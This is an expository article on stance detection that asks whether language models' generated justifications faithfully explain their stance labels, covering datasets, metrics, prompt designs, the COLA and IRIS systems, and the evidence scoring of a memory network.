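# Whether generated justifications explain a language model's stance labels, and how to test them

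## Stance labels, justifications and the meaning of faithfulness

Stance detection is the task of working out from a text whether its author is for or against a target, which can be a person, policy, movement or claim. The output is a stance label, usually favor, against or neutral. Analysts use these labels to follow public opinion, check rumors and map the arguments in a debate.

Older stance classifiers returned only a label, but language models can also return a justification, a sentence or two giving a reason for the label. Justifications are easy to obtain and usually read well, but they may have little to do with how the model arrived at the label. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the label. Determining whether a justification is faithful is much harder than generating one.

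### Stance is not sentiment

The usual definition of the task comes from the competition described in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016), which asked systems to decide whether a tweet's author favors a given target or opposes it, or whether neither inference is likely. The tweet need not mention the target, and about 65% of the abortion tweets in the data contain none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice". In one example, a tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, and the correct label for the target "Donald Trump" is "against". Another tweet, which defends the rights of pregnant women, is labeled "favor" for the target "legalization of abortion" but would be labeled "against" for the target "pro-life movement".

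Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language, is a different property from stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had crowd workers label the same tweets for both. For the target "climate change is a real concern", 72.8% of the test tweets were in favor, yet 51.5% used negative language. For atheism, 59.1% of tweets were positive in tone, yet 72.7% were against the target, presumably because a tweet praising God uses positive language while opposing atheism.

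They also calculated how well a perfect sentiment detector would predict stance. They took the true sentiment labels and, for each target, treated positive sentiment as either "favor" or "against", whichever worked better. On the climate target this scored 34.3 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for answering "favor" every time.

An invented example shows the gap in a single post:

- **Post:** "No snow again this winter, and now they want to cut the money for wind farms. What a disgrace."
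- **Target:** climate change is a real concern
- **Label:** favor
- **Justification:** "The author treats the snowless winter as a sign of a warming climate and objects to cuts to wind farms, so they see climate change as a real concern."

The post is entirely negative in tone and never mentions climate change. A reader reaches "favor" by assuming that missing snow stands for warming and that people who defend wind farms tend to worry about the climate. The justification states both assumptions. The post could also have been written by someone who misses skiing and owns shares in a turbine company, so the 2016 annotators had to choose the most likely reading.

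### Two settings, four datasets

Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, distinguish two versions of the task. In one, the target is a noun phrase such as "gun control" and the labels are pro, con and neutral. In the other, the target is a full position, such as "We should disband NATO", and the labels are agree, disagree, discuss and unrelated. The noun-phrase version is mostly used for short posts and the full-position version for news articles, but the two versions can overlap. For example, the 2016 competition used favor and against labels for the target "Climate change is a real concern", which is a full position.

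That competition's dataset, SemEval-2016 Task 6, holds 4,870 English tweets on six targets. The organizers found tweets by their hashtags, deleted those hashtags, and had at least eight people label each tweet. They kept the tweets on which 60% or more of the annotators agreed. Annotators judged fewer than 1% of tweets truly neutral, so the organizers merged these with the tweets that gave no clue to a stance, under the label "neither". That label therefore nearly always means that the tweet gives no basis for a verdict, and a justification for it has to explain the absence of evidence for a stance. Only 3.8% of the 395 training tweets on the climate target, or about fifteen, are labeled "against".

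Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021) collected 21,574 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders for *P-Stance*. They dropped the "none" label because annotators could not agree on it. This raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also deleted or neutralized hashtags like #NeverBernie, since a model could predict the label from them and ignore the rest of the tweet. Such a shortcut could also make justifications misleading, because a model that relied on the hashtag could still write a fluent sentence about health policy.

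Allaway and McKeown built the VAST dataset from reader comments in a *New York Times* debate section. It covers 5,634 topics, half of which have only one example. One comment can have several labels. For example, a reader who wants restaurants to pay staff properly is pro on "living wage" and con on "restaurant owners". The annotators produced only 350 neutral examples, so Allaway and McKeown made most of the rest by pairing comments with random topics from elsewhere in the data. The neutral label is easy to justify for these pairs because the comment isn't about the topic.

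The Fake News Challenge of 2017 is the main dataset for articles, with 75,385 pairs of a headline and an article. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS et al., 2018) examines it in detail. In one example, the headline is that Palestinians are fleeing floods in Gaza after Israel opened dams. An article that reports this as fact is labelled "agree", one that gives the claim and then Israel's denial without taking a position is labelled "discuss", one built around the denial is labelled "disagree", and a story about Apple is labelled "unrelated". The "disagree" article also contains a sentence about evacuated families that would support the headline if read alone. Finding the passage that a label rests on is therefore a separate problem. Memory networks, which store passages separately and score each one against the claim, are one way to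 approach it.

People also find this task hard. When Hanselowski and colleagues asked five raters to label 200 pairs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.686. Without the unrelated pairs, it fell to 0.218. When agreement is that low, a label that most readers would reject can still have a sensible justification.

### Scores, and where the task stands

Most results on tweets use a score called F_avg. For each label, precision P is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that the system finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Then

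F_avg = (F1 for favor + F1 for against) / 2

A system gets no credit for correctly labeling a tweet "neither", but labeling a "neither" tweet "favor" lowers its precision for "favor". When all five main SemEval targets are pooled, a classifier that always gives each target's most common label scores 65.2, close to the 67.8 of the winning entry in 2016. The same classifier scores around 40 when each target is scored separately. A pooled score in the sixties is therefore weak evidence that a system uses the content of the tweets.

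Scores on VAST usually average F1 over all three labels (macro-F1), so they are not comparable with F_avg. The Fake News Challenge gave a quarter of a point for telling related from unrelated pairs and the other three quarters for the exact label. Hanselowski and colleagues pointed out that a system could have scored 0.833, beating the winner's 0.820, by sorting related from unrelated pairs correctly and answering "discuss" for every related one. They recommended macro-F1, which gives that strategy 0.444.

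Language models now label stance well without being trained on the task, though their performance varies between datasets. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 40 datasets and reports a macro-F1 for GPT-4 of 89.5 on one about climate misinformation and 53.1 on one about vaccines. The survey describes a shift from single prompts to systems that look up background information and reach a label in several steps, but it still lists explainability among the fundamental obstacles.

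Newer models have not made trained classifiers obsolete. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested several models with reasoning switched off. On VAST, GPT-5.6 scored 78.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 79.9 after training on the dataset. On Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 did better than the trained model, scoring 73.6 to its 60.9.

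For justifications, the pattern of a model's errors matters more than its average score. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) graded examples by how much inference they require and tested four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, all now old. On easier tweets, the models' errors tended towards "against". In the hardest band, the models defaulted to "neutral", which made up 75% of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Fifteen remedies, including reasoning prompts, retrieval and debate between model instances, mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A default like this helps to determine the label but is unlikely to appear in a justification, which discusses the post.

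### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Work on language models still uses essentially the same definition of faithfulness. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a very similar one.

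The snowless-winter post shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that a classifier answers "favor" whenever a post contains the words "wind farms". The justification about warming and clean energy is then plausible but unfaithful, since neither idea affected the label. The justification "The post contains the words 'wind farms'" would be completely faithful, but most readers would rightly think it a terrible reason, because the same rule would give "favor" to a post calling wind farms a monument to the climate hoax.

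A system's design can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. The training rewards text that sounds like a human explanation, but does not tie that text to the classifier's decision. They add that this is dangerous when someone relies on the explanation, such as a judge reading why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

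People therefore cannot check faithfulness by reading and rating explanations. If they knew enough about how the model worked to judge, they would not need the explanations. Explanations can also make users better at their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and perform better, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used. Comparing explanations with correct labels does not test faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe the mistake.

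### The claim about ChatGPT

The first prominent claim about language models explaining their own stance labels came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. In *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) asked ChatGPT to label the stance of tweets towards a target. In their revised results, it scored an F_avg of 78.0 when the target was Hillary Clinton, compared with 54.5 for the best earlier system not trained on that target.

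They also asked the model to explain its answers. For two tweets in favor of Clinton, one explicit and one implicit, they called its answers "perfect explanations". From this they concluded that ChatGPT classifies stance by "logic reasoning instead of pure probability calculation". They showed two more answers from cases where the model had declined to give a label, and suggested that such explanations could help identify flawed tweets whose stance nobody could determine.

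Zhang and colleagues displayed four answers and tested none of them. They did not change the tweets to see whether the label followed the stated reason, or count how often the explanations held up over the dataset. They relied on their own impression that the answers made sense, which is a judgment of plausibility. The model wrote each reason after giving its answer, with both the tweet and the answer in its context, so a model that had answered "favor" by default could have produced the same text. The contrast between logic and probability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because a language model generates text by computing probabilities for the next word whether or not its reasoning is sound.

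More recent systems often build the explanation into the classifier instead of generating it afterwards. In *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella (2026) present a system that ranks possible rationales for each stance and uses them to guide its prediction. They describe this system as having "inherent interpretability". By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that claim needs the same tests as an explanation written after the prediction.

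The tests rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the work they surveyed. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which justifies deleting the supposedly important words to see whether the label changes. Jacovi and Goldberg did not necessarily endorse this third assumption, and it is shaky because the effect of one word can depend on another. In the winter post, for example, "cut" means little without "wind farms".

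They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They asked instead for measures of degree, which might show that a method is faithful enough for one task, or for one kind of input, and not for another. Six years later the field still has no agreed definition. *RFEval* (2026) says as much and settles for what one can observe in a model's text: whether the answer fits the written reasoning, and whether it changes when someone alters that reasoning. (The word "stance" in that work means the model's own position on a question, not an author's position on a target.)

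## How a language model is made to give a label and a justification

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. A written justification can therefore affect a label only if the model writes the justification first. Developers arrange the two in several ways, some of which prevent the justification from affecting the label.

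### Label first, reason after

The most direct prompt asks for a label and then a reason. For the post about the snowless winter, it could be:

> Is this post in favor of, against or neutral towards the target "climate change is a real concern"? Give the label, then explain it in one sentence.

If the model answers "favor" and then writes a sentence about warming and wind farms, that sentence cannot have influenced the label. It may still accurately explain the label, because whatever led the model to "favor" can also shape the explanation, but the design does not ensure this. ChatGPT also gave the label first when it produced the explanations that Zhang and colleagues called perfect.

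Many models reason before they answer even when nobody asks them to, so the order of the visible text can be misleading. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models not to show any working on mathematics questions, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Under a milder instruction, between 44% and 68% of the long answers contained a real reasoning step, depending on the benchmark. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers. The visible reply of such a model may begin with the label even though the model reasoned at length first, and the sentence under the label is then a second account, written after the decision.

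Ariel and colleagues got around this by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model after 16 tokens. For stance, a developer could start the reply with "Label:", stop the model after one word, and ask for the reason separately.

### Reason first, label after

Putting the reasoning before the answer is called chain of thought:

> Think step by step about what this post implies about the target, then finish with one label: favor, against or neutral.

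Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, write this arrangement as two steps. If x is the input, z the reasoning and y the label, then

z ~ p(z | x), and then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The model draws the reasoning from a distribution that depends on the input, then draws the label from one that depends on both the input and the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore influence the label, but the model can also take the label straight from the post in the input and ignore the reasoning. Researchers check for this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the label changes.

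A stricter design hides the input from the network that picks the label. The 2020 thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* did this for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One network wrote an explanation, and a second predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell slightly, from 83.96% to about 81.6%. The explanation must have influenced the label, since the second network read nothing else. But the thesis also points out that explanations in this dataset make it easy to tell which label they were written for. The first network could therefore have chosen a label first and signaled it through its wording, in which case the explanation would have conveyed the label without being the reason for it.

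### A reason for a label already supplied

> The author of this post is in favor of the target "climate change is a real concern". Explain why.

In this case the label comes from outside, so the justification cannot have influenced it. The label may also differ from the one the model would have chosen. If the model is given "against" instead, it might write, "The author calls the money spent on wind farms a disgrace, which suggests that they think the climate threat is exaggerated." That misreads the post, but it sounds like any other justification.

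Developers mostly use such texts as material for another model. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a large model write an argument for each of four stances (support, oppose, neutral and irrelevant), even where the argument is wrong. A smaller classifier then receives the tweet and some of the resulting text. The four stances were assigned before the arguments were written, so the arguments had no effect on them, but the arguments can affect the smaller model's label.

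Other developers put the texts into the prompt as worked examples. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had got wrong, had the same model explain the correct answers, and showed it those explanations before new questions. Adding explanations to worked examples often raised accuracy on classification tasks. Dhaini and colleagues call these texts self-explanations, although each one explains an answer the model had not given.

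A different model also has to write the justification when the labels come from a system that writes no text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested such systems, called "decision models", which score a list of options in one pass and return a choice with probabilities. On the stance task, the commercial decision model Jev reached a macro-F1 of 73.4, higher than 16 of the 19 language models they tested and close to the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 75.8.

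### Label and reason as two tasks

A model can also learn to label and to explain as separate tasks. In *Reasoner Outperforms*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2024) trained small models this way on the SemEval-2016 tweets, using reasons written by GPT-3.5.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 label the tweets, and it scored an F_avg of 70.15. They judged that the reasons it gave while labeling were often unfaithful, so they supplied the correct label and had GPT-3.5 write every reason by completing a sentence beginning "The comment is classified as [Stance] towards [Topic] because".

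They then trained T5, an open model that turns one text into another, and FlanT5, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions. Each came in three sizes, from 80 million to 780 million parameters. One set of models learned to give only the label, and another to write the reason and then the label. The third set learned both tasks, with a prefix to tell them apart. For the winter post, the two inputs to T5 would be:

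> Stance: climate change is a real concern. No snow again this winter...
>
> Explain: climate change is a real concern. No snow again this winter...

The first should produce "favor" and the second a reason. Training minimized a joint loss:

L = α L_stance + (1 − α) L_rationale

L_stance is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct label, and L_rationale is high when it gives a low probability to the words of GPT-3.5's reason. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each task gets.

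| Model | Label only | Reason first | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 80M | 60.81 | 50.05 | 64.66 |
| T5, 250M | 65.54 | 58.46 | 67.40 |
| T5, 780M | 68.46 | 64.47 | 76.79 |
| FlanT5, 80M | 66.30 | 54.13 | 66.80 |
| FlanT5, 250M | 73.56 | 60.89 | 74.53 |
| FlanT5, 780M | 78.76 | 72.29 | 79.72 |

*F_avg on SemEval-2016, averaged over three training runs.*

Writing the reason first gave the worst score for every model. Yuan and colleagues say this is because the models were small and had only about 3,000 training examples, so they often wrote poor reasons and then drew wrong labels from them. If that is right, the reasons influenced the labels and made them less accurate.

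Training on two tasks gave the best scores, but the gain varied a lot between models. The largest T5 gained 8.33 points over label-only training, while no FlanT5 model gained as much as one point. Yuan and colleagues tried values of α, the weight on the label task, from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result for each model. Label-only training has no such setting to tune, so the small FlanT5 gains are weak evidence that training on two tasks is better. The best α was 0.2 for the largest T5 and 0.1 for the largest FlanT5, so 90% of the weight for that FlanT5 model went to writing reasons.

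They also report beating GPT-3.5 by up to 9.57 points. Unlike their model, GPT-3.5 was not trained on the dataset, and the largest FlanT5 already beat it by 8.61 points when trained on labels alone.

T5 produces the label and the reason in separate runs, so the reason it gives for a particular post cannot have influenced that post's label. GPT-3.5's reasons did influence T5's labels indirectly, because training on them changed the parameters that both tasks share. For FlanT5, Yuan and colleagues used a single prompt with the stance field above the explanation field, so the model gives the label first if it fills the fields in order.

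Yuan and colleagues say that "faithful" rationales, meaning ones consistent with the correct label, improve the training of small models. That is a sensible requirement for training data, but a rationale can meet it without showing what caused a prediction. GPT-3.5 had made no prediction to explain, because it had been told the answer, and T5 learned to imitate the resulting text. Yuan and colleagues scored only the labels their trained models gave, not the reasons.

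### Several roles and a judge

Lan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, divided the work between seven roles, all played by GPT-3.5. Their system, COLA, has three stages:

1. **Analysis.** A "linguistic expert" describes the grammar, rhetoric and choice of words. A "domain specialist" explains the people, parties and events in the post and how they relate to the target. A "social media veteran" covers hashtags, slang and tone.
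2. **Debate.** Three debaters, one for each label, receive the post and all three analyses. Each has to pick the three best pieces of evidence for its assigned label and argue for it.
3. **Judgment.** A judge receives the post and the three arguments and chooses a label.

For the winter post, the prompts for one debater and for the judge would run roughly like this:

> You think this post is against the target. Choose the three strongest pieces of evidence from the analyses and argue for your view.

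> Here are the post and the arguments that it is in favor, against and neutral. Choose one label and write nothing else.

There is only one round, and the debaters never see each other's arguments, so this is less a debate than three separate briefs.

The judge reads the arguments before it chooses a label, so they can influence its choice. When Lan and colleagues removed the debaters and gave the judge the analyses directly, F_avg fell from 71.0 to 39.2 on the legalization of abortion and from 67.5 to 53.4 on climate change, which shows that on the whole the arguments do influence the label. However, the argument for the chosen label is not necessarily the reason the judge chose it, because the judge also sees the post itself, and at least two of the three arguments support labels that the judge rejects.

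The user reads the judge's explanation rather than the debate. To obtain explanations, Lan and colleagues had the judge return a label followed by an explanation of up to 100 tokens. This is again the label-first design, so the explanation could not have shaped the label, although the debate could have. When they gave these explanations to GPT-3.5 as hints, its scores mostly rose, which shows that the explanations help to predict a label but not that the judge relied on them.

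Debate can also make labels worse. On the 187 SemEval posts that needed the most inference, Niu and Zhang found that a plain prompt gave the right label 58.3% of the time. Accuracy was 50.8% when the model reflected on its own answer, 47.1% after several model instances debated, and 31.0% when the debating instances represented different cultural camps. This last method labeled 105 posts "favor", although only five in the set were.

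### Rationales as the classifier's input

The IRIS system, which Upadhyaya and colleagues describe as inherently interpretable, links rationales more closely to the label. It uses two kinds of rationale, both produced by the language model Llama 3.1. The first is selected evidence, meaning every sequence of words in the post that might suggest a stance. The second is a three-to-five-line description of the post's language, covering qualities such as empathy and absolutism. For the winter post, the evidence could include "No snow again this winter" and "cut the money for wind farms", and the description might mention anger and blunt wording.

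A ranking model then compares each word sequence with three collections of other posts, one for each stance, and turns the results into three scores that add up to 1. If the score for one stance is more than 0.3 higher than each of the others, the system treats the sequence as relevant to that stance. It keeps up to three relevant sequences, chosen for variety, along with some irrelevant ones.

The classifier receives the linguistic description with one relevant sequence at a time and predicts a stance for each. The final label is the majority vote among these predictions, or neutral if there is no majority. Irrelevant sequences are excluded from the vote but still affect training. The system multiplies the ranking-stage loss by 0.9 when a relevant sequence leads to the correct stance or an irrelevant one leads to a wrong stance, and by 1.1 otherwise.

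The classifier therefore receives only the target and both kinds of rationale, not the full post, which is an advantage over a justification added after the label. With half the training data, IRIS reached a macro-F1 of 85.56 on the unseen topics in VAST, compared with 81.43 for the best earlier system in the comparison.

The highlighted words still leave much of the label unexplained. The linguistic description is used in every vote, and since Llama wrote it after reading the whole post, it may indicate the stance by itself. A user who sees only the highlighted words cannot tell how much they contributed. In Upadhyaya and colleagues' experiments, ranking and selecting word sequences gave 83.06 without any description, so the sequences can account for most of the performance on average, but this doesn't show how much they contributed to any single label. The rationales also don't show why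 Llama picked those words or how the classifier used them to choose a stance.

The design is stronger than the evidence that its rationales are faithful. Three master's students rated how well the rationales matched the model's true reasoning, giving the word sequences 4.36 out of 5 and the descriptions 4.25. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such ratings also applies here.

### Whether asking for a justification changes the label

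Asking for a justification can change the label, even when the model gives the label first. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had models label 1,675 pairs of tweets by whether the second supports, denies, questions or merely comments on the first. Requesting an explanation raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 59.62% to 63.72% and lowered that of Google's PaLM 2 from 62.55% to 60.04%. All of these accuracies are poor, since always answering "comment" would score about 84%.

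The effect on sentiment labels was far larger. When Atreja and colleagues asked for an explanation, the share of film reviews that ChatGPT called neutral rose from 19.68% to 54.37%, and its accuracy fell from 46.11% to 36.21%. To extract the labels, they discarded everything after the word "explanation", which suggests the label usually came first. If so, the request shifted the labels before the model had explained anything.

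Reasoning before giving the label has usually improved results on stance data slightly. Adding chain of thought improved GPT-3.5 on all ten of Lan and colleagues' test sets, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), where models also have to identify the targets, F1 rose from 65.05 to 69.25 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B but only from 70.64 to 71.06 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) reports that adding reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 4.23%. The main exceptions are Yuan and colleagues' small models and Niu and Zhang's hard posts.

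The effect of chain of thought also varies on other tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains on mathematics and logic but much smaller ones elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' irony task, like stance labelling, depends on what an author implies, though they did not test stance itself. On the irony task, chain of thought raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 from 44.02 to 66.07 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 70.19 to 61.97. Across their five datasets, larger models typically gained one to three points.

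Built-in reasoning modes show a similar pattern. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), turning on reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on fine-grained emotions but failed to help in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found reasoning models only slightly more accurate than the best non-reasoning model.

Requiring some kinds of explanation lowers accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports 92% accuracy on sentiment when the model gave only a label, 88% when it explained after the label, and 85% when it explained before it. The explanation was a numerical score for every word, which may be an unhelpful way to think about a film review. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports that accuracy on images fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more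 complex.

Asking for quoted evidence may be safer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that doing so raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points on two of five datasets and made little difference on the others. GPT-4 mostly did better when it gave the label before the evidence, but the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

All these comparisons assume that the model does not reason in the label-only condition. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had stopped the models from reasoning. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the answer, but by 16.0 points compared with leaving it no room for working. They did not test stance, where the gap could well be smaller. Still, a small gain in a stance experiment may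 only mean that the model reasoned in both conditions.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many labels change. If asking for reasons corrects ten labels in a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the labels are different. This matters for an analyst who labels a million posts with a short prompt to save money and later asks for justifications on a few hundred of them. If the second prompt makes the model label the post again, the justification is for the new label, which may differ from the original. The analyst can keep both labels, count how often they disagree, and set aside the justifications where they do.

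## How a memory network points to the evidence for its label

Memory networks, an older design, explain a label by pointing to passages in the input instead of writing new text. The network scores the stored passages, then uses those scores to compute its answer. A developer can show users the highest-scoring passages as evidence. Because the scores are used to produce the answer, they seem a better basis for an explanation than a sentence written afterwards.

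### Scoring stored sentences against a question

The standard design comes from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, who tested it on very short stories followed by a question. The network turns the question into a vector u (a list of numbers) and each sentence i into two vectors, m_i for matching and c_i for content. It then computes

p_i = softmax(uᵀ m_i)

o = Σ p_i c_i

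answer = softmax(W(o + u))

To score a sentence, the network multiplies the question vector u and the sentence vector m_i entry by entry and adds up the results. This score, uᵀ m_i, is large when the sentence matches the question. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then takes the weighted sum of the content vectors, adds the question vector, and uses a learned matrix W to pick the answer.

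The network can also repeat the search, with o + u as the new question. In one story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. On the first pass, 0.88 of the weight fell on the sentence about John taking the milk. By the third pass, all of it was on the sentence about John moving to the hallway, where the milk is. On questions that need two facts, as this one does, a second pass cut the error rate from 62.0% to 15.6%.

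The network learned to find the relevant sentences from questions and answers alone, which made the design attractive for tasks where nobody has marked the evidence. Training without marked evidence reduced accuracy, however. With 1,000 training questions per task, the best such network got 12.4% of answers wrong, compared with 6.7% for an earlier memory network trained with the supporting sentences marked.

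### From an article to a stance label

*Automatic Stance Detection Using End-to-End Memory Networks* (Mohtarami, Baly and colleagues, 2018) adapted the design to the Fake News Challenge. The claim replaces the question, and the memory holds the first nine paragraphs of the article.

Two networks encode each paragraph. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the words in order and carries information forward, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) looks at five words at a time. For paragraph j, let m_j be the LSTM's vector and c_j the CNN's. Another LSTM and another CNN encode the claim as s and s′. The model then works as follows:

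1. It computes t_j, the word overlap between the claim and paragraph j. The measure is TF-IDF similarity, which gives more weight to rare words than to common ones.
2. It multiplies m_j by t_j. This first gate shrinks the vectors of paragraphs that share few words with the claim.
3. It computes a similarity score P_j = sᵀ M m_j, where M is a matrix learned in training.
4. It multiplies c_j by P_j, which is the second gate.
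5. It computes a second similarity score Q_j = s′ᵀ M′ c_j, with another learned matrix M′.
6. It averages the gated CNN vectors over all the paragraphs, and adds the highest and the average values of t_j, P_j and Q_j.
7. It passes all of this, along with s and s′, to a small neural network that gives a probability for each label.

The matrices let the model learn which features of a claim go with which features of a paragraph. Unlike Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network, this one doesn't apply a softmax to the paragraph scores, so they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

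The explanation consists of the paragraphs with the highest Q_j and, within them, the five-word snippets that best match the claim. Snippets are five words long because the CNN processes five words at a time. The model records which words produced each CNN output and uses M′ to score them. Training used only the stance labels because the dataset has no marked evidence.

Because each gate is a multiplication, the final score of a paragraph is a product of three numbers:

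Q_j = t_j × (sᵀ M m_j) × (s′ᵀ M′ c_j)

Here m_j and c_j are the vectors before gating. If a paragraph has no word overlap with the claim, t_j is zero and so is the final score. Its CNN vector also becomes zero, so a paragraph containing only "This is complete rubbish" adds nothing to the average in step 6. The product can also give a positive score to a paragraph that matches the claim badly on both comparisons, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

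### A worked example

Suppose the claim is "The council will close the wind farm", and an invented article has two paragraphs:

- **Paragraph A:** "Rumors that the council would close the wind farm spread on Monday."
- **Paragraph B:** "The mayor called the story nonsense and said the farm would stay open."

The correct label is "disagree", and paragraph B is the reason. Real vectors have 100 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the claim vector s be (1, 2), and let M be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5, which leaves the first feature unchanged and halves the second. Then sᵀM = (1, 1), and each paragraph's score before gating is the sum of its two entries.

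| | Paragraph A | Paragraph B |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM vector | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Score before the first gate | 2 | 3 |
| Word overlap with the claim | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score after the first gate | 1 | 0.6 |

Paragraph B matches the claim better, but paragraph A repeats more of the claim's words, so the gate ranks A first. Their scores, 1 for A and 0.6 for B, then scale the CNN vectors. To rank first in the end, B would have to match the claim about 1.7 times as well as A in the CNN comparison. Otherwise the user sees paragraph A, which is about the rumor, as the evidence for the label "disagree".

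The label could still be correct, because step 6 averages over both paragraphs, including the mayor's denial. The model would then have used a paragraph it ranked second.

### Results on the Fake News Challenge

The memory network reached a macro-F1 of 56.75, above the 46.13 of the organizers' baseline and close to the 57.79 of the winning entry. When Mohtarami and colleagues replaced the learned matrices with a plain dot product, the score fell to 50.21. The matrices seem to help, but the dot-product version also had about a quarter fewer trainable parameters, which may explain some of the drop.

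Later models have surpassed these scores. A year later, Slovikovskaya (2019), in *Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task*, trained the language model RoBERTa on the challenge data combined with a second corpus and reached 78.12. The largest gains were on "disagree". According to *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021), earlier challenge systems had an F1 of at most 18 on that label, and RoBERTa raised it to 58. Pangtey and colleagues organize their 2025 results table entirely by type of language model. The memory network is still worth studying because readers can follow every step from the stored passage to the label, and because Mohtarami and colleagues tried to measure how good its explanations were.

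### How people rated the snippets

Mohtarami and colleagues took 100 pairs of a claim and an article whose correct label was "agree" or "disagree", and judged the top five pieces of evidence for each pair by hand. In 76 cases the model gave the correct label and, in their words, "arguably adequate snippets". They also reported the precision of the evidence at each rank, for three sizes of passage:

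| Passage | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five words | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Neighboring snippets merged | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Whole sentence | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The precision figures for five-word snippets must describe each rank separately, so the first snippet was correct in 28% of cases, the second in 32%, and so on. Precision at rank k usually means the share of the first k items that are correct. Under that definition, a precision of 0.35 at rank 3 would give an average of 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 correct snippets among the first three, and 0.25 at rank 4 would give 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 among the first four. That is impossible, because adding a fourth snippet cannot lower the count.

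On that reading, the order of the top five snippets is almost no help to a user, since the fifth was good slightly more often than the first. The same reading explains how 76 cases out of 100 could pass when most snippets were bad. If the ranks were independent, about 84% of the pairs would have at least one good snippet among the five. So 76 is roughly what one would expect if a single good snippet was enough to pass, and it is a poor measure of how good the first snippet a user sees would be.

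Precision was much higher for whole sentences, but a sentence counted as selected if it contained at least one of the chosen snippets. A whole sentence is more likely to include a good reason because it is longer, and the model had not picked out the extra words. Showing whole sentences still makes sense, because five words are often too few to read as a reason. Mohtarami and colleagues list "according to previous reports" as useful support for a claim, but that phrase could appear in an article on any side.

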